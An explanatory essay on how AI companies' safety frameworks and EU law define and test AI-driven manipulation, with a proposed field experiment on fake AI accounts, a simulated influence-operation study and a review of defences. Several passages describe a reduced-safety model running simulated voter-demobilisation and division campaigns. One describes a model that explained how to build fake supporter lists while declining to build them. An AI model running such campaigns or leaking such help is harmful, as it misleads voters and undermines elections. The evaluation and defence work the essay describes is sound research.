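Most of the definitions of dangerous AI influence that companies and regulators used in late 2026 mention behaviour as well as beliefs. On paper, they could cover a campaign that changes what people do without changing their views, but the tests for dangerous influence are narrower than the definitions.

### What companies count as manipulation

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous abilities to test for before it releases a model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company said the framework now prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations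 of misuse.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and finds the company's case unconvincing. OpenAI's criteria make some sense for gradual shifts in opinion, which leave society time to respond. But they are a poor reason to ignore demobilisation, because a voter who learns the real election date a day late can no longer vote.

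OpenAI took up the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with EU and Californian law. The framework defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference, a definition that doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change. But OpenAI has set three levels of dangerous ability for cyberattacks and none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

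One advantage of monitoring is that investigators can see what a user is trying to do. In February 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the police were running a large effort to suppress dissent. A persuasion score would not have revealed that aim. But the company can't monitor models that people download and run themselves.

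Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory level for manipulation. A model reaches it if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would probably follow. Read literally, this definition excludes campaigns that change only behaviour. It also excludes campaigns aimed at people who never talk to the model, such as those who see a crowd of fake accounts or miss news of a protest among filler posts. Google recommends only moderate security for a model at this level, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly. That expectation seems right for persuasion but not for a coup, which can succeed or fail in one night.

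Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study design that measures behaviour as well as attitudes. Researchers measure participants' attitudes before and after they talk to an AI, and also give them a chance to act. This design can show whether the AI influences the people it talks to, but not what those people then expect of their neighbours.

### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

Of Anthropic's two safety policies, only the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements, covers manipulation. The capability thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research.

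Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

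Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms. The model could create accounts, post and track results over several simulated weeks, while the platforms banned some accounts and limited how often others could post. In one scenario it had to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and in another it had to inflame divisions between social groups. Its median scores at the hardest setting were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, up from 24.0 and 23.5 for the earlier Mythos 5.

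Those scores were in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the test's maximum, and Claude had played the people the model was trying to influence. The first scenario is a clear case of demobilisation, which makes this test broader than most. However, the score measures how well the model ran the campaign, not whether a real voter would have stayed at home. A model that could reliably mislead voters about the election date might fall short of Tier 2, because it would not need to build trust or change any lasting belief.

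Anthropic also tests whether its models refuse harmful requests, and such a test can cover any kind of influence without a theory of how that influence works. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67 per cent of 300 harmful requests about elections, and appropriately in 90 per cent of longer conversations. In one of these conversations, a user kept asking for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but while declining, it described how to make one.

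Another test uses 1,350 pairs of requests to compare how the model treats opposing political views. A company's model could score perfectly on this test even if the company reminded only one party's supporters to vote.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if nobody changes their opinion of a candidate or policy. An AI caller that gave voters the wrong election date would probably break this rule, but a company that sent accurate voting reminders only to one side's supporters probably would not, because it would not deceive the recipients.

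The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, its Safety and Security Chapter gives makers of the most advanced models one way to meet their obligations under the Act. The code treats harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This is broader than Google's definition because distorting either behaviour or beliefs is enough.

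The last column below is a judgement based on the wording of each rule.

| Rule | What it turns on | Would it cover a campaign that convinces nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Leaves persuasion to other policies | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Changed behaviour and severe harm | Yes, but OpenAI has set no level to test against |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Changed beliefs and behaviour, and severe harm | Only if people who talk to the model change some other belief, such as how many others will protest |
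| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | How much of a campaign the model can run, plus trust and lasting beliefs at Tier 2 | Yes at Tier 1, probably not at Tier 2 |
| AI Act ban | Changed behaviour and significant harm | Yes, if it manipulates or deceives |
| EU code of practice | Changed behaviour or beliefs | Yes, if it uses deception or personalised targeting |

Harm is the hardest part to prove. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A campaign that kept 2,000 people away from a protest would cause neither, even if the protest would otherwise have brought down a government.

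### What a fuller test would record

The petition experiments showed that effects on attitudes are a poor guide to effects on actions. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they had learned from the AI. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with attitude change but −0.15 with signing the petition.

A fuller test would measure real actions and what participants think others believe and will do. It would let participants speak under their own names, because people may keep an opinion but stop expressing it. It would also follow whole groups and their members' friends, since influence can reach people who never saw the original message.

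### An experiment with no, few or many AI accounts

Suppose a city is deciding whether to close the streets around its schools to cars, and a survey finds that 60 per cent of residents approve. Researchers recruit 6,000 residents, divide them into 300 online discussion groups of 20, and let them talk for two weeks. A hundred groups, chosen at random, contain no AI accounts. In another hundred, two AI accounts each post ten messages a day against the plan. In the last hundred, twenty AI accounts post those same twenty messages, one each per day.

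The groups with few AI accounts see the same arguments as the groups with many, so any difference between them should come from how many people seem to be making those arguments. The group-chat experiment with three AI agents could not isolate that effect.

At the end, the researchers measure three things separately:

- **Private opinion.** Participants rate the plan anonymously from 0 to 100.
- **Perceived opinion.** They estimate how many residents approve and how many members of their group will act, with a small reward for accuracy.
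- **Public action.** They can sign an open letter for or against the plan, with their names visible to the group, or register to speak at a council hearing.

Participants also divide a small donation between the two campaigns in secret. If AI accounts reduce public support for the plan but not secret donations to it, social pressure is a likely reason. The researchers vary the order of the questions, so that people's own answers don't always shape their guesses about others. For each participant, they also survey one friend who never used the platform.

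The experiment has to assign whole groups because members influence each other, but this makes the results less precise. If members of a group resemble each other slightly (a correlation of 0.05), 2,000 people in groups of 20 provide about as much information as 1,030 unconnected people. If 30 per cent would normally sign the letter in favour, the experiment could reliably detect a change of about six percentage points.

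The table shows what the main patterns would mean, comparing groups that had many AI accounts with groups that had none.

| Private approval | Estimated approval among others | Public support for the plan | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | No change | Falls | The arguments persuaded people |
| No change | Falls | Falls | Supporters kept their views but felt outnumbered |
| No change | Falls | No change | People believed in the fake majority but did not care |
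| No change | Falls | Rises | Supporters thought the plan needed their help |
| No change | No change | Falls | Fear of abuse, distraction or extra effort kept people quiet |
| Falls | Falls | No change | People changed their minds but not enough to act |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Persuasion, pressure or both |

A test that measures only private opinion would show no change if supporters kept their views but stopped signing. It would also overstate the danger if people changed their minds but did not act on it.

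Even if people felt outnumbered and stopped signing, feeling outnumbered might not be why they stopped. To check, the researchers show a random half of the participants the true survey result just before they can sign. If signing recovers among those people, their mistaken view of others probably caused the drop. If it doesn't, they may have feared abuse from the other accounts.

Participants would have to agree in advance that the researchers might withhold some information. Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone which accounts were AI and send letters only for people who still wanted to sign. This would protect the council from a distorted result. It would also show whether a fake crowd can still influence people after they learn it was fake, which the threshold models suggest is sometimes possible.

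The results would still come from paid volunteers discussing a safe subject. Someone who signs a letter about school streets might not join an illegal strike, and researchers can't ethically use fake accounts to start or stop one.

### Simulated people

Simulations avoid that problem because no real person can get hurt. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social network where AI-run "operators" try to influence AI-run "civilians". A manager program gives the operators private instructions, and each campaign goes through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. The researchers ran each of two campaigns 13 times with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and compared every run with one that had no operators.

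On a scale from 0 to 10, one campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132. The other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three results were statistically significant, but this shows only that the simulator produces them consistently.

The size of the changes depends partly on a formula. When a civilian sees a post, a language model judges it, and the civilian's belief then changes by

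persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × rate × direction × the judge's confidence

If these values are 0.5, 0.6, 1, 1, 0.1, −1 and 0.8, the belief falls by 0.024. If the researchers had chosen a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would have fallen by twice as much. Olejnik and colleagues say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

Like most experiments on people, the simulation mainly measures attitudes. Its formula has no term for what a civilian thinks others believe, so a thousand fake accounts in the simulation can affect a civilian by supplying more posts, but not by making resistance look hopeless. Researchers could add such a term, but they would need evidence from people to decide how large it should be.

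The simulated civilians' posts did not closely follow their beliefs. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by almost the same amount, but by the end about 2.9 per cent of the measured civilian posts concerned Russia and 1.0 per cent concerned insects. The researchers did not track topics in the comparison runs, so it is unclear how much of this the campaign caused.

Simulations are more useful for testing defences, because the researchers know which simulated accounts are fake and can count how many a detector misses. Schroeder and colleagues recommend such tests before every election. A detector that catches simulated operators may still fail against real ones who behave differently.

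### Defences and their costs

A platform could require proof that each account belongs to a real person. This would make it much harder to mislead people about how many others agree with them by faking a crowd. It would not stop real supporters from harassing an official, or a government from broadcasting its own strength. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people lack formal identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They would also regulate the companies that sell fake engagement.

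Real-name rules could harm dissidents most. Suppose 1,000 real critics of a government and 1,000 bots post anonymously. A real-name rule removes every bot, but also frightens 800 of the critics into silence. Readers can now trust that every account belongs to a real person, but they see only 200 critics and may conclude that almost nobody shares their views. Cryptographic credentials could in principle show that an account belongs to one person without revealing who that person is. Dissidents would still have to trust the issuer, and a hostile government could refuse to give them credentials.

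Platforms can instead look for accounts that coordinate, which doesn't require anyone to prove who they are. Simple bots are easy to detect because they post the same words at the same time, but AI accounts can vary both. Real activists also coordinate, so a detector may mistake a strike committee for a swarm of AI accounts, and a government could use that mistake as an excuse to silence the committee. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want independent audits and public reports. The reports should include how many accounts are fake, because a vague warning could make people distrust a group made up mostly of real people.

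Reliable polling is the most direct way to address false impressions of public opinion, and it works best when the results become common knowledge. But people may lie to pollsters where honesty is dangerous. List experiments, which hide individual answers, can help if respondents trust them. Accurate polls can also discourage action, because supporters may learn that they really are a minority or, as in Hong Kong, that enough others plan to march without them.

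Labels on AI images do little when people share an obvious cartoon to show loyalty, but labels on accounts could help against fake crowds. Schroeder and colleagues propose an optional "AI shield", a program that marks posts likely to come from a swarm of AI-run accounts and lets the user hide them. It scores posts on the user's own device, which protects privacy. But the shield would help only people who installed it, and a citizen wrongly labelled as AI might struggle to prove they were human.

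They also suggest using AI agents to post corrections, clearly labeled as coming from AI. These agents would have to be selective, because answering every suspicious post could bury the human conversation they are meant to protect.

Governments could also limit automated political contact, for example by requiring AI callers to identify themselves or capping the number of unsolicited messages. A cap would restrict reach, which texting campaigns depend on most. It would also hurt small campaigns that can't afford canvassers, and volunteers who use AI to reach voters in other languages. Foreign operators would probably ignore it.

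A cap on unsolicited messages would also not cover messages from an assistant that people already use. A better rule would require the assistant's owner to send any election reminder to every eligible user in the area and to let auditors check the records. Auditors might see sensitive information about users, so they should get totals by area instead of individual conversations.

None of these measures would stop a government from using its own records to send protesters accurate threats. Limits on what data the police may collect and how long they may keep it would do more to prevent this, provided the country passes them while its courts can still enforce them.
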